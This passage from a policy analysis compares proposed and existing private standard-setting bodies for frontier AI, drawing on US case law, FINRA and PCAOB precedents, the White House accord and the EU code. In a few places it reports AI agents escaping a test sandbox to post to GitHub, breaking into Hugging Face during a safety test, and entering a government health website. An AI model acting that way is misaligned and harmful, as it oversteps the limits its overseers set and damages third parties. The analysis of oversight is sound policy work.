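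The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the same powers in 2023. It reasoned that the FTC could write rules against overbroad subpoenas or onerous searches, and it later relied on the FTC's power to reconsider penalties from scratch. The Fifth Circuit answered that an agency cannot use its own rules to change the division of work that Congress wrote into the Act. Congress can avoid this dispute in an AI law by putting the supervisor's controls over investigations in the statute itself.

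HISA pointed to FINRA as a precedent, but the Fifth Circuit found that the SEC has much stronger powers over FINRA than the FTC has over HISA:

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over HISA |
|---|---|---|
| Change the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the amendment |
| Investigate and enforce the rules itself | Yes | No |
| Take away the body's enforcement role | Yes | No |
| Remove its directors | Yes, for cause | No |
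| Who may bring civil suits | The SEC | HISA |

Copying the SEC's oversight of FINRA would put an AI body in a stronger legal position, but it would not guarantee that the body survives a court challenge. The Fifth Circuit gave no opinion on whether FINRA is lawful. It also noted that the courts that ruled in FINRA's favor in older cases had not considered a nondelegation challenge to private enforcement.

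The same opinion mentions a stricter form of control that an AI law could borrow. Under the False Claims Act, private people can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, but the government can take over a case, veto a settlement or have the suit dismissed. The private body's public supervisor could have the same powers over any case the body opens, and could receive notice before the body demands a developer's records. Routine tests would not require notice if the supervisor had approved the testing program in advance.

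The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. In June 2025 it vacated the decisions of the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits and told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit reaffirmed its view in December 2025, and the Fifth reaffirmed its own in June 2026. The Eighth Circuit, which had sided with the Sixth in 2024, had not issued a new decision by July 2026.

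Oklahoma and other states have asked the Supreme Court to hear the Sixth Circuit case. The docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) lists a petition filed on May 15 and an August 28 deadline for responses, extended twice. The Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold, so HISA still operates in that court's region except in Louisiana. Anyone drafting an AI law before the Supreme Court acts should assume that the stricter view might win.

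### Industry members and fair treatment

The horsemen also argued that HISA violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment, by letting people regulate their own competitors. They lost, mainly because of the Act's conflict-of-interest rules. Under these rules, HISA's board and its independent committees cannot include people with financial interests in the regulated horses, officers of industry organizations, or the employees and close relatives of either group.

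An AI board with developers' employees on it could not use that defense. It would have to rely on its independent majority and on the supervisor's power to overrule it. Industry members should at least stay out of decisions about a named competitor, such as whether it violated a standard, since those decisions most resemble what the Court rejected in *Carter Coal*. They could still comment on general standards.

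### Penalties that take effect before public review

FINRA tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded that FINRA likely could not expel the firm before the SEC reviewed the merits. As the Cato Institute explains in its commentary, expulsion can shut a firm out of the securities business. A successful appeal might come too late to save it.

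The court was ruling on a request for a preliminary injunction, so it predicted who would likely win and did not issue a final judgment. It let FINRA's hearing go ahead as long as any expulsion waited for SEC review. It did not settle whether fines, suspensions or investigations also need prior government review, or whether the government must appoint FINRA's hearing officers.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to expulsion is an order to keep a model off the market. The Cato commentary proposes that a federal agency either issue such orders itself or promptly review them before they take effect. In a division that fits *Alpine* well, Thomas would have the supervisor handle major violations that call for suspending a model or imposing a large fine, and the private body handle lighter sanctions such as extra testing.

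Leaving a dangerous model available during the review is unsafe. The supervisor should therefore be able to suspend a model temporarily in its own name, relying on the private body's test results, and hold a full review afterwards. Fines are less urgent and could wait, as NERC's penalties do, until the supervisor has had time to examine them.

Individual horsemen have also claimed a right to a jury trial in cases that HISA currently sends to arbitration. Courts have let several such challenges proceed but have not yet decided whether someone who agrees to HISA's rules in order to race knowingly gives up such rights. An AI law could avoid this question for the largest penalties by having the supervisor seek them in court.

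### Who may appoint and dismiss the leaders

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers without that consent. These rules cover government officers, so whether they apply to a standard-setter's leaders depends heavily on whether the body is legally private or public.

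Courts can treat a corporation as part of the government even if its founding law calls it private. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a case about Amtrak, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law to pursue public objectives and permanently keeps the power to appoint most of its directors. HISA does not meet this test, because its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the Act and it selects its own directors. The PCAOB does, because Congress created it and the SEC appoints all its members.

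That status made the PCAOB subject to presidential control. Sarbanes-Oxley allowed the SEC to remove a board member only for cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection and let the PCAOB keep operating. The SEC has since been able to dismiss board members at will.

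The Supreme Court went much further in June 2026. President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court held that this limit was unconstitutional. It voted 6 to 3 and explicitly overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

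The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer for his subordinates only if he can dismiss them. It relied heavily on the First Congress, which in 1789 treated removal as a power the president already had. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, all of which the Court considered executive work. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed commissioners, argued that Congress could reasonably protect some officers. The Court replied that this principle would have no clear limit and could extend to most of the Justice Department.

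The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it left open the status of the Federal Reserve and certain specialized courts. The SEC and FERC also write rules and bring cases, so its reasoning almost certainly covers their members. Thomas concludes that any agency supervising an AI body will be under political control, and that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another.

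The majority also argued that agencies shielded from the president often become more subservient to Congress. Accounting offers some support for this, since the SEC's chairman urged FASB in 1994 to give way on stock options after the Senate had objected in a resolution. But the president's power to dismiss a supervisor's leaders is a more direct means of control than a Senate resolution.

Thomas looks to the private board for independence instead. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This would protect their jobs, but a public supervisor could still overrule their standards. The nondelegation doctrine requires the supervisor to have final authority, and after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss whoever leads it.

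His rule on removal is also legally risky. The Fifth Circuit cited the fact that only HISA's own board could remove its directors as one reason HISA was not subordinate to the FTC. An AI law would be safer if it let the supervisor remove a director for proven misconduct or neglect, after a hearing. The SEC already has a similar power over FINRA's directors. The at-will rule in *Slaughter* should not apply to the AI body's directors if that body counts as private.

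Dividing appointments among several public institutions would make an AI board harder to capture, but it also creates a legal risk. If Congress created the board and public officials permanently held the power to choose most of its members, a court would probably treat it as part of the government. Its members would then need valid appointments as officers, and the president would have a strong claim to control their removal. To stay private, the board would have to choose most of its own members, with public officials limited to filling a minority of seats or vetoing candidates.

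### The argument that FINRA is itself unconstitutional

Some lawyers think no version of this design can work. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) sets out the position of the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group that also argued it in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Morgan argues that FINRA exercises executive power when it examines firms, enforces federal securities law and writes rules, and that only properly appointed officers, which FINRA lacks, may exercise that power. He concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized", whether the private body regulates brokers or AI.

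The usual reply is that public approval and review cure the defect. In Thomas's design, the supervisor would make the final decision on the rules, hear appeals and could act against developers directly. This is a good answer under the nondelegation doctrine, where the question is whether the private body is subordinate. It doesn't fully answer Morgan's objection, because he accepts that the SEC can approve, edit or veto FINRA's rules and still objects to who does the examining and enforcing.

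The horseracing case offers a better reply. A Texas racetrack company made much the same argument about HISA's directors, relying partly on a 2007 Justice Department opinion that the Appointments Clause covers anyone with significant and continuing government authority, even a private employee. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim because HISA is private under *Lebron*. The court added that Congress could not escape the Constitution by giving a private company unchecked power, since the nondelegation doctrine would prevent that.

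The court also acknowledged that only the Supreme Court could replace *Lebron* with the approach in the 2007 opinion. Morgan is therefore asking for a change in the law as lower courts now apply it. The justices have recently taken a broad view of presidential control, so the request isn't far-fetched.

An AI law should prepare for that outcome. It could transfer the private body's enforcement powers to the supervisor if a court struck them down, while letting the body continue to draft standards and run tests. The supervisor would need enough staff to take over, which is another reason to fund it properly from the start.

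### Agreements between competing developers

Competitors can usually agree on a technical safety standard without a special statute, because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. Their legal risk is lowest if the procedure is open, evidence supports the requirement, and each company remains free to set its own prices and decide what to sell. After *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, they also have good reason to keep interested companies from controlling the outcome.

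An agreement to limit competition is much riskier, even if the motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that the alleged harms of competition were not a valid defense. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably agree on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but agreeing to delay all new models by six months would expose them to a lawsuit.

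Thomas wants Congress to pass an antitrust exception. In the meantime, he suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can exempt participants from antitrust liability. The developers could then form an early version of the AI body and submit testing guidelines to the government's AI testing center. The government could require companies that want federal contracts to follow the approved guidelines.

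A voluntary body would also raise fewer constitutional problems, since it could not compel evidence or fine anyone. But Thomas expects developers that join early to set norms that are likely to persist, and he offers this as a reason to join. The exemption should therefore cover only written safety standards that the testing center has approved after public comment, and each standard should expire unless the center reapproves it.

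## Judging the bodies proposed or created for frontier AI

By the autumn of 2026, three of the largest developers were preparing a voluntary body much like the one Thomas suggests as a first step, except that no government office would approve its standards. The idea began that summer as a plan for a regulator under federal supervision. Other arrangements that divided the work between companies and governments in very different ways were also taking shape in the White House, California and Europe.

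### Google's white paper and Hassabis's essay

In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI regulation. Google's white paper adopted FINRA's structure and called the new body a "FARO", according to Thomas. The white paper proposes that the rules cover foreign models and that, in the long run, each country test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals.

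Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating similar tests in every market. It would also make each country depend on the strictness of the others, and a developer might move to wherever the tests were easiest. Countries could reduce this risk by keeping the right to retest a sample of the models that others had approved.

In his own essay, published in July, Hassabis calls for a standards body to test frontier models for cyber, biological and "deception" or agentic risks (agentic risks come from models that carry out long tasks by themselves). TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Kahn (2026) explains in *A FINRA for AI?* that the body would also develop the benchmarks that determine which models count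 as "frontier".

This board could be harder for developers to control than FINRA's. Suppose it had 15 members: eight independent experts, three people from industry, two from government and two from the open-source community. The industry members would need five other votes to pass a rule, while FINRA's industry governors need two. But companies release many open-weight models, and if their employees took the open-source seats, industry would have five votes and need only three more.

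Hassabis would start with voluntary testing. Developers would share their models for review "up to 30 days before release", in the wording TechCentral quotes, while Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days. Under the "up to" wording, a developer could share a model three days before release and still comply, which would probably leave too little time to design new tests, find a problem and check the fix.

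Even a firm 30-day requirement would leave out models that a company is still using only internally. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model running in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the wider internet. The model had instructions to post a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then broke out and posted the result before a review tied to the release date would have taken place.

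Testing would become compulsory for models sold in the United States once the body's methods had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis thinks this could happen quickly, but developers could always argue that the methods needed more work. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepts the practical case for starting voluntarily but wants a clear and precise plan for making the system mandatory, as well as independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. A founding law could provide such a plan by setting a date on which testing becomes compulsory unless the oversight authority publishes reasons for a delay.

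Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body will need highly paid engineers and a lot of computing power. He would apply the rules to open and closed frontier models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. The exemption protects small companies from costs they can't afford, but a well-funded start-up could train a model as dangerous as Google's. The exemption should therefore depend on what a model can do, not on the company's age.

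The essay quickly won support from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Their reactions are evidence that the idea was politically possible in July, but little evidence of whether it would protect the public, since companies that expect some kind of regulation have good reason to prefer a body they help to run.

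### The plan for a regulator under the SEC

Kahn and Thomas both rely on Bloomberg's July report, which cited unnamed sources, to describe the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan at the time, and it did not become public policy.

"Reporting to the SEC" could mean different degrees of oversight, since the SEC can amend FINRA's rules but does not approve each of FASB's standards. The plan's value would have depended on which powers Congress gave the SEC over the new body, and on where the SEC found people to evaluate tests for biological or cyber risks. Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the expertise and the security-clearance system for this work. If the SEC became the supervisor, the law could require it to get a published opinion from the government's AI testing center before approving a safety standard.

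An AI body modeled on FINRA would also have some of its weaknesses. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", as a warning to investors. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting found FINRA labeled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it may benefit from finding fault with brokers. FINRA might also know things about the 13 that aren't in the public records. But an AI body could also leave such a power unused, so it should have to explain why it has not restricted a developer that meets the published criteria.

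Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low. He argues that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules. Frontier developers are richer than most brokerages, so a fixed fine would deter them even less. A delayed release would probably worry them more than a fine.

### Thomas's design

Thomas gives the fullest plan for a supervised AI body. The body would at first cover any organization with a model trained using at least 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 53. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies above a minimum revenue. Thomas's plan has no such minimum, so it would include a start-up that had trained a frontier model but sold nothing. He reasons that taking part would cost little compared with the computing.

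Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a developer can train a model partly on the outputs of a stronger one and may reach a dangerous ability with fewer operations. Thomas would therefore have the supervisor update the threshold, eventually replace it with a test of capabilities, and designate individual companies that had plainly arranged their work to avoid the rules. The private body could advise on these decisions, but the supervisor would make them. This arrangement is safer than Hassabis's plan, in which the private body defines "frontier" and established developers could use their influence to have the definition cover a rival or exclude themselves.

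He would have the member companies elect the industry governors instead of giving each company its own seat. Elections keep the board small and make it harder for one company to push a rule that suits only itself. But they can also shut out a minority. Suppose five developers elect four governors, with each developer casting one vote for each seat. Three developers that vote together can win all four seats. If each developer could instead give all four of its votes to one candidate, the other two could together be sure of electing at least one governor. FINRA reserves seats by firm size for a similar reason. A frontier AI body would need some such protection because one group of members can capture it, as happened at the NASD.

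The technical staff would draft the rules with help from engineers on loan from the developers. The board would adopt the rules but not originate them. This separation is useful, but the engineers would be in much the same position as the accounting partners who helped write auditing standards before 2002. They would know where a strict threshold would hurt their employers most. The body should publish which outside engineers worked on each draft and let its own staff choose the thresholds.

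A different group of staff would examine developers. They would audit the choice of training data, the training itself and the monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests even if only its developer was going to use it, so the rules would have covered OpenAI's escaped model before anyone planned to release it. If a developer disputed a finding, the examiners would first seek a settlement that fixed the problem. The developer could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

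Thomas also wants each developer to appoint safety officers, who would form a committee with direct access to the body's board. Some officers would need a license from the body before they could sign off on a safety test. He hopes the license would give them a professional standing they could take to another employer, as actuaries and lawyers can. That could make them more willing to refuse to sign off. But the developer would still pay their salaries, so the board would need to hear from safety officers in private and protect those who raised concerns.

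Thomas thinks most federal departments would make poor supervisors. The Energy Department, for instance, has no culture of regulating, and a new agency would take years to create. He would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's testing center and separate it from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate. Commerce traditionally promotes industry, but he thinks the party in power will shape the supervisor's attitude in any department. That may be true of its political leaders, but the habits of its career staff could still make a difference, and a department that promotes AI exports would have a conflict of interest when a safety rule threatened those exports.

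Foreign companies would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model to American businesses until the private body had certified it. Thomas argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and that companies on US stock exchanges already follow rules that foreign firms did not write. But a body that American developers helped govern would still decide whether their foreign competitors could sell in the United States. It would be better for the supervisor to make that decision, using the body's test results.

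The supervisor would set the rules for open-weight models itself, so that developers of competing closed models would not write them. It could also keep a public registry of the models that had passed its tests, and pay for the testing. Anyone who deployed a registered model would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not retrained it to weaken its safeguards. Businesses would have reason to comply, but someone running a downloaded model at home might not. Thomas accepts this gap because businesses account for most of the use. But most of the danger from terrorists may come from use outside businesses, since terrorists would avoid a supervised provider anyway.

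### How the public plan became a private one

On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

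The companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. Congress was also moving slowly ahead of the November elections.

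Two companies outside the group therefore helped to stop the public version, while three members went ahead with a version that nobody supervises. On the evidence so far, this isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since Zuckerberg and Huang may sincerely believe that regulation would do more harm than good, and officials had their own objections. But the outcome constrains the industry less than the July proposals would have.

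The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four tasks for it:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- defining how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- accrediting independent auditors

The second and third tasks could improve on SB 53, which lets each developer decide what its promises mean. If every company had to describe its safeguards in the same terms, outsiders could compare them. The companies had not decided whether the Authority would run safety tests itself. Some members of the working group thought the government's testing center lacked the resources to run all the tests needed and wanted the Authority to add to its work, but how the two would divide the testing was unsettled.

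It was also unclear who could join. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough on benchmarks set by the Authority. A company could then be subject to rules that its competitors had written before it was a member.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs limits but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate". Cohere competes with these companies and would gain if they had less influence. His complaint about participation is still fair, and the three founders could answer much of it by giving outsiders votes before adopting the first standards.

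The list of possible leaders includes Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was science adviser to President Biden. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached some people on the list. Well-known leaders would bring attention and perhaps some independence, but the auditors' Public Oversight Board had distinguished members too. If Christiano took a role, he would have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

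An aggregator reported that the Authority had launched in October, but this is unconfirmed. Stan notes that its enforcement powers have not been set out. Without a statute, it could expel a member or withdraw its approval, but a developer that found a standard too expensive could leave. In this respect the Authority would be weaker than the auditors' program before 2002, because an accounting firm that left that program still faced the SEC, which already regulated company accounts.

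Its standards might still acquire legal weight in California. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a standard that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all adopted would fit that phrase. Courts might also treat it as evidence of good practice in cases like the class action OpenAI faces over a July incident, in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, during a safety test. This could help a defendant that had taken part in writing the standard, because it could present its own rule as the practice of the whole industry.

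### The White House accord

On September 29, five days after The Information's story, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but according to Duball, the White House announced no way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

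The accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that these controls are "operating as intended", and an external auditor or evaluator assesses this too. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed.

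The weakness lies in the words "as intended", because the company sets its own target. If one developer aimed to block 99% of dangerous requests, another aimed to block 80%, and each met its target, both would pass, even though the second lets through 20 times as many. The peer review that cleared Arthur Andersen in 2001 had a similar weakness.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company hires its own auditor. The signatories promise to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", so they would write any common standard themselves. Under the four layers, the auditor's report goes to the company's board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish it.

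Officials met the companies on December 3, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they announced. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for their controls in place and will "aim to" have their board committees meet.

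The dates show that the White House is following up on the accord, but the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could reasonably spend that month learning how a company works. It could also end up helping the company decide what it should later be audited against, and auditors are slow to criticize systems they helped design. The companies could avoid this by agreeing on one written minimum, publishing it and barring their auditors from drafting it.

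Meta and Nvidia both signed the accord after their chief executives had opposed a public regulator. One explanation is that the accord commits them to little that they would not do anyway. Zuckerberg called the accord a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do, and according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord has one advantage over the Standards Authority in that it already includes Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It could reach more of the industry if the signatories adopted a strict common standard.

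The two arrangements could also combine to raise a concern familiar from auditing before 2002. The Authority would write standards and accredit auditors, and under the accord developers would choose and pay those auditors. The industry would then control the standard, the auditor's license and the auditor's fee, even though each step looks like independent oversight on its own. A simple improvement would be for the Authority to assign an accredited auditor to each developer by lot and collect the fee itself, so that no auditor could win business by being lenient.

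### California's outside verifiers

California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, its developer would have had a defense against liability in court.

This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to. But certifiers would have competed for developers' business, and a developer could have chosen whichever one offered the defense on the easiest terms. People injured by a badly certified model would have borne the consequences. The attorney general's power to withdraw a designation would have helped, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

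A later version gave the writing of standards to a state commission. This was an improvement because certifiers could no longer compete by offering laxer standards, though they could still differ in how strictly they applied the same standard. The scheme signed into law in September 2026 is voluntary and uses independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government designates to assess AI systems. A voluntary scheme may help careful developers show that they are careful, but it doesn't cover developers that choose not to be assessed.

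AB 1405, a related California measure, provides for a state registry of AI auditors. Registration gives the PCAOB most of its power over audit firms. An AI registry will give the state similar power only if registered auditors' audits are the only ones that count for legal purposes and the state can remove auditors for bad work; otherwise it will mainly be a directory.

The registry could also record what auditors receive from developers. After the Hugging Face incident, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved, and OpenAI reportedly supplied about $400,000 of credits for the work. There is no sign that this changed METR's findings, and the investigation would have been hard without expensive computing. But a company under investigation should not set its investigator's budget. All developers could pay in advance into a common fund for such costs, so that investigators would not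 have to ask the company they are investigating.

### The European code of practice

The European Union used outside experts to draft a code of practice and kept the legal power with public authorities. Its AI Act (2024) imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable models, but states many of these duties in broad terms. Article 56 provides for the code, which explains how to meet them.

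The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, organized the drafting of the code. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote successive drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The developers also met separately with the chairs, which some civil society groups criticized as privileged access. The final code came out on July 10, 2025. On August 1, the Commission and a board of member state representatives judged it adequate.

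Signing the code is voluntary. Most of the leading American companies signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, a company that left the Standards Authority would escape all of its rules.

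Article 56 also says that the Commission may set its own common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. This resembles the arrangement Thomas wants, in which outside experts write the first text and a public authority can replace it. The drafters and the developers both knew that the Commission might replace a weak code with its own text.

In practice, the threat may be smaller than it looks. The AI Office organized the drafting and would have been embarrassed to reject the code, and the Commission has less reason to replace a code it has already accepted. The code's safety chapter also leaves some of the most important choices to developers. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, though it must justify both. An authority that wanted a common threshold for, say, help with biological weapons would have to find the code inadequate or get the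 experts to revise it. SB 53 leaves similar choices to developers.

The European arrangement produced a text but no permanent private standard-setter. The Commission inspects and punishes, so developers have less chance to influence enforcement from the inside. The main potential advantage of a standing private body over the EU's approach is that it could update its rules faster than a large public consultation can. Other governments may go further toward direct regulation. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would propose legally binding standards and a public regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

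### The arrangements compared

The table uses the 2025 version of SB 813 because that version has a distinct design in which developers get a legal reward for using private certifiers.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Public power over the text | Board and funding | Who checks | Backstop | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's white paper | Industry body on FINRA's model | Federal supervision | Industry pays; little detail on the board | Little detail | Little detail | Binding, if Congress passes a law |
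| Hassabis's essay | Standards body | Federal supervision; little detail on powers | Independent majority; mostly industry money | The body tests models before release | Little detail | Voluntary, later a condition of US release |
| Bessent plan | Independent body on FINRA's model | SEC oversight; powers not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thomas's design | The body's staff draft, its board adopts | Approve, remand, amend or replace | Independent majority of two or three; levy on computing | The body's examiners, including for internal models | Supervisor can write rules and enforce them | Binding, if Congress passes a law |
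| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body founded by three developers | None | Leaders under discussion | Accredited auditors; its own testing undecided | None | None |
| White House accord | Each company, with joint standards to follow | None | A committee of each company's own board; each hires its auditor | Internal team and external auditor | None | Voluntary |
| SB 813 (2025 version) | Private certifiers | Attorney general chooses the certifiers | Separate certifiers, each with its own | The certifiers | Attorney general can withdraw a designation | Voluntary, with a defense in court |
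| EU code of practice | Independent experts, after consultation | Commission and member states judge adequacy | No permanent board | Developers assess themselves; the Commission enforces the Act | Commission can set common rules | Code voluntary, underlying duties binding |

Thomas's design does best on most of these points, but it is still only a proposal. Congress would change it, and the companies that helped stop an executive order in September would lobby to weaken it. Their first targets would probably be the levy, the supervisor's power to amend and the coverage of internal models. A bill without those three provisions would still resemble a FINRA for AI, but it would lose most of the design's protection against industry capture.

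The Standards Authority and the accord are much weaker, though they can start sooner. Neither gives an official any power over a standard. The easiest way to correct this would be for the developers to submit the Authority's standards to the government's testing center and promise to follow them only in the form the center approves. This would not require an act of Congress. The promise would have no legal force, but a developer that broke it would have to explain publicly why it had rejected the government's version.

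The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of all these arrangements because it happened during testing and affected a company other than the developer. Hassabis's review before release would not have covered it unless the body had also set rules for how developers run their own tests. The accord addresses the right danger, since its signatories promise to stop models from hacking into systems, but it lets OpenAI choose the controls and pay the person who checks them. Thomas's examiners could have inspected the sandbox beforehand, but it is impossible to know whether they would have found the weakness.

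The Authority's planned rules on reporting incidents would have helped mainly after the incident, though that could still be valuable. In November 2026, the Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate after another incident, in which an agent got into a government health website. A reporting standard should therefore set a deadline in hours or days for telling both the victim and the authorities. It should also cover tests and internal use, and let someone other than the developer decide whether an event was serious enough to report.

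## Whether the model suits frontier AI

All the private-body proposals borrow from industries that differ from frontier AI in important ways. Governments could instead write the standards themselves. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, a senior Democratic senator and the Australian government each proposed something similar.

### The argument for a supervised private body

Thomas makes the fullest case for a private body. It has three premises:

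1. The government can't hire enough experts, or change its rules fast enough, to regulate frontier AI by itself.
2. A body that developers pay for and help to staff can do both.
3. Public oversight can keep that body honest.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages by exempting it from federal pay scales and the usual comment periods, and by making the industry cover its costs. He doubts that Congress would, because it has repeatedly combined these features in self-regulatory organizations but never in a direct regulator. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further and claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI.

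The government already has some ability to test frontier models. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that its testing center has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. IFP, a think tank, recommends raising the center's budget from $10 million to at least $84 million a year, which is still less than a quarter of the PCAOB's budget. The government could therefore fix some of its weakness by spending more.

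The PCAOB is a bigger problem for Thomas's argument, because it works outside the civil service and yet no audit firm has a vote on its board. The difficulty of hiring engineers is therefore a reason to put an AI body outside the civil service, but not to give developers votes. Thomas separately argues for those votes on the grounds that much of what a regulator needs to know is unwritten knowledge that only insiders have and a subpoena can't extract. But engineers on loan and advisory panels could supply much of that knowledge without giving developers votes.

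The government can also move fast, and is slow mainly when it follows procedures that let other people see and challenge its decisions. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic shut down its newest models, and they stayed off for 19 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that officials were reviewing models without published criteria or fixed timelines, and that the White House intends to keep its review framework secret.

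A private body with binding powers would also need many of those procedures, which is the Cato Institute's main worry about the model. Thomas notes that even a full revision of a FINRA rule often takes only a few months. That speed is an advantage over legislation, but a smaller one over an agency with good emergency powers.

Industry funding doesn't guarantee industry expertise. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece by a member of INPO's advisory board, argues that nuclear peer review worked because the industry supplied its best experts. It expects few AI companies to lend their key engineers, since they would fear losing staff and trade secrets. It proposes recruiting engineers who already worry about AI safety and paying them well enough to stay. This could work, but it would rely on salaries to attract the experts, and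 a public levy could fund those just as well.

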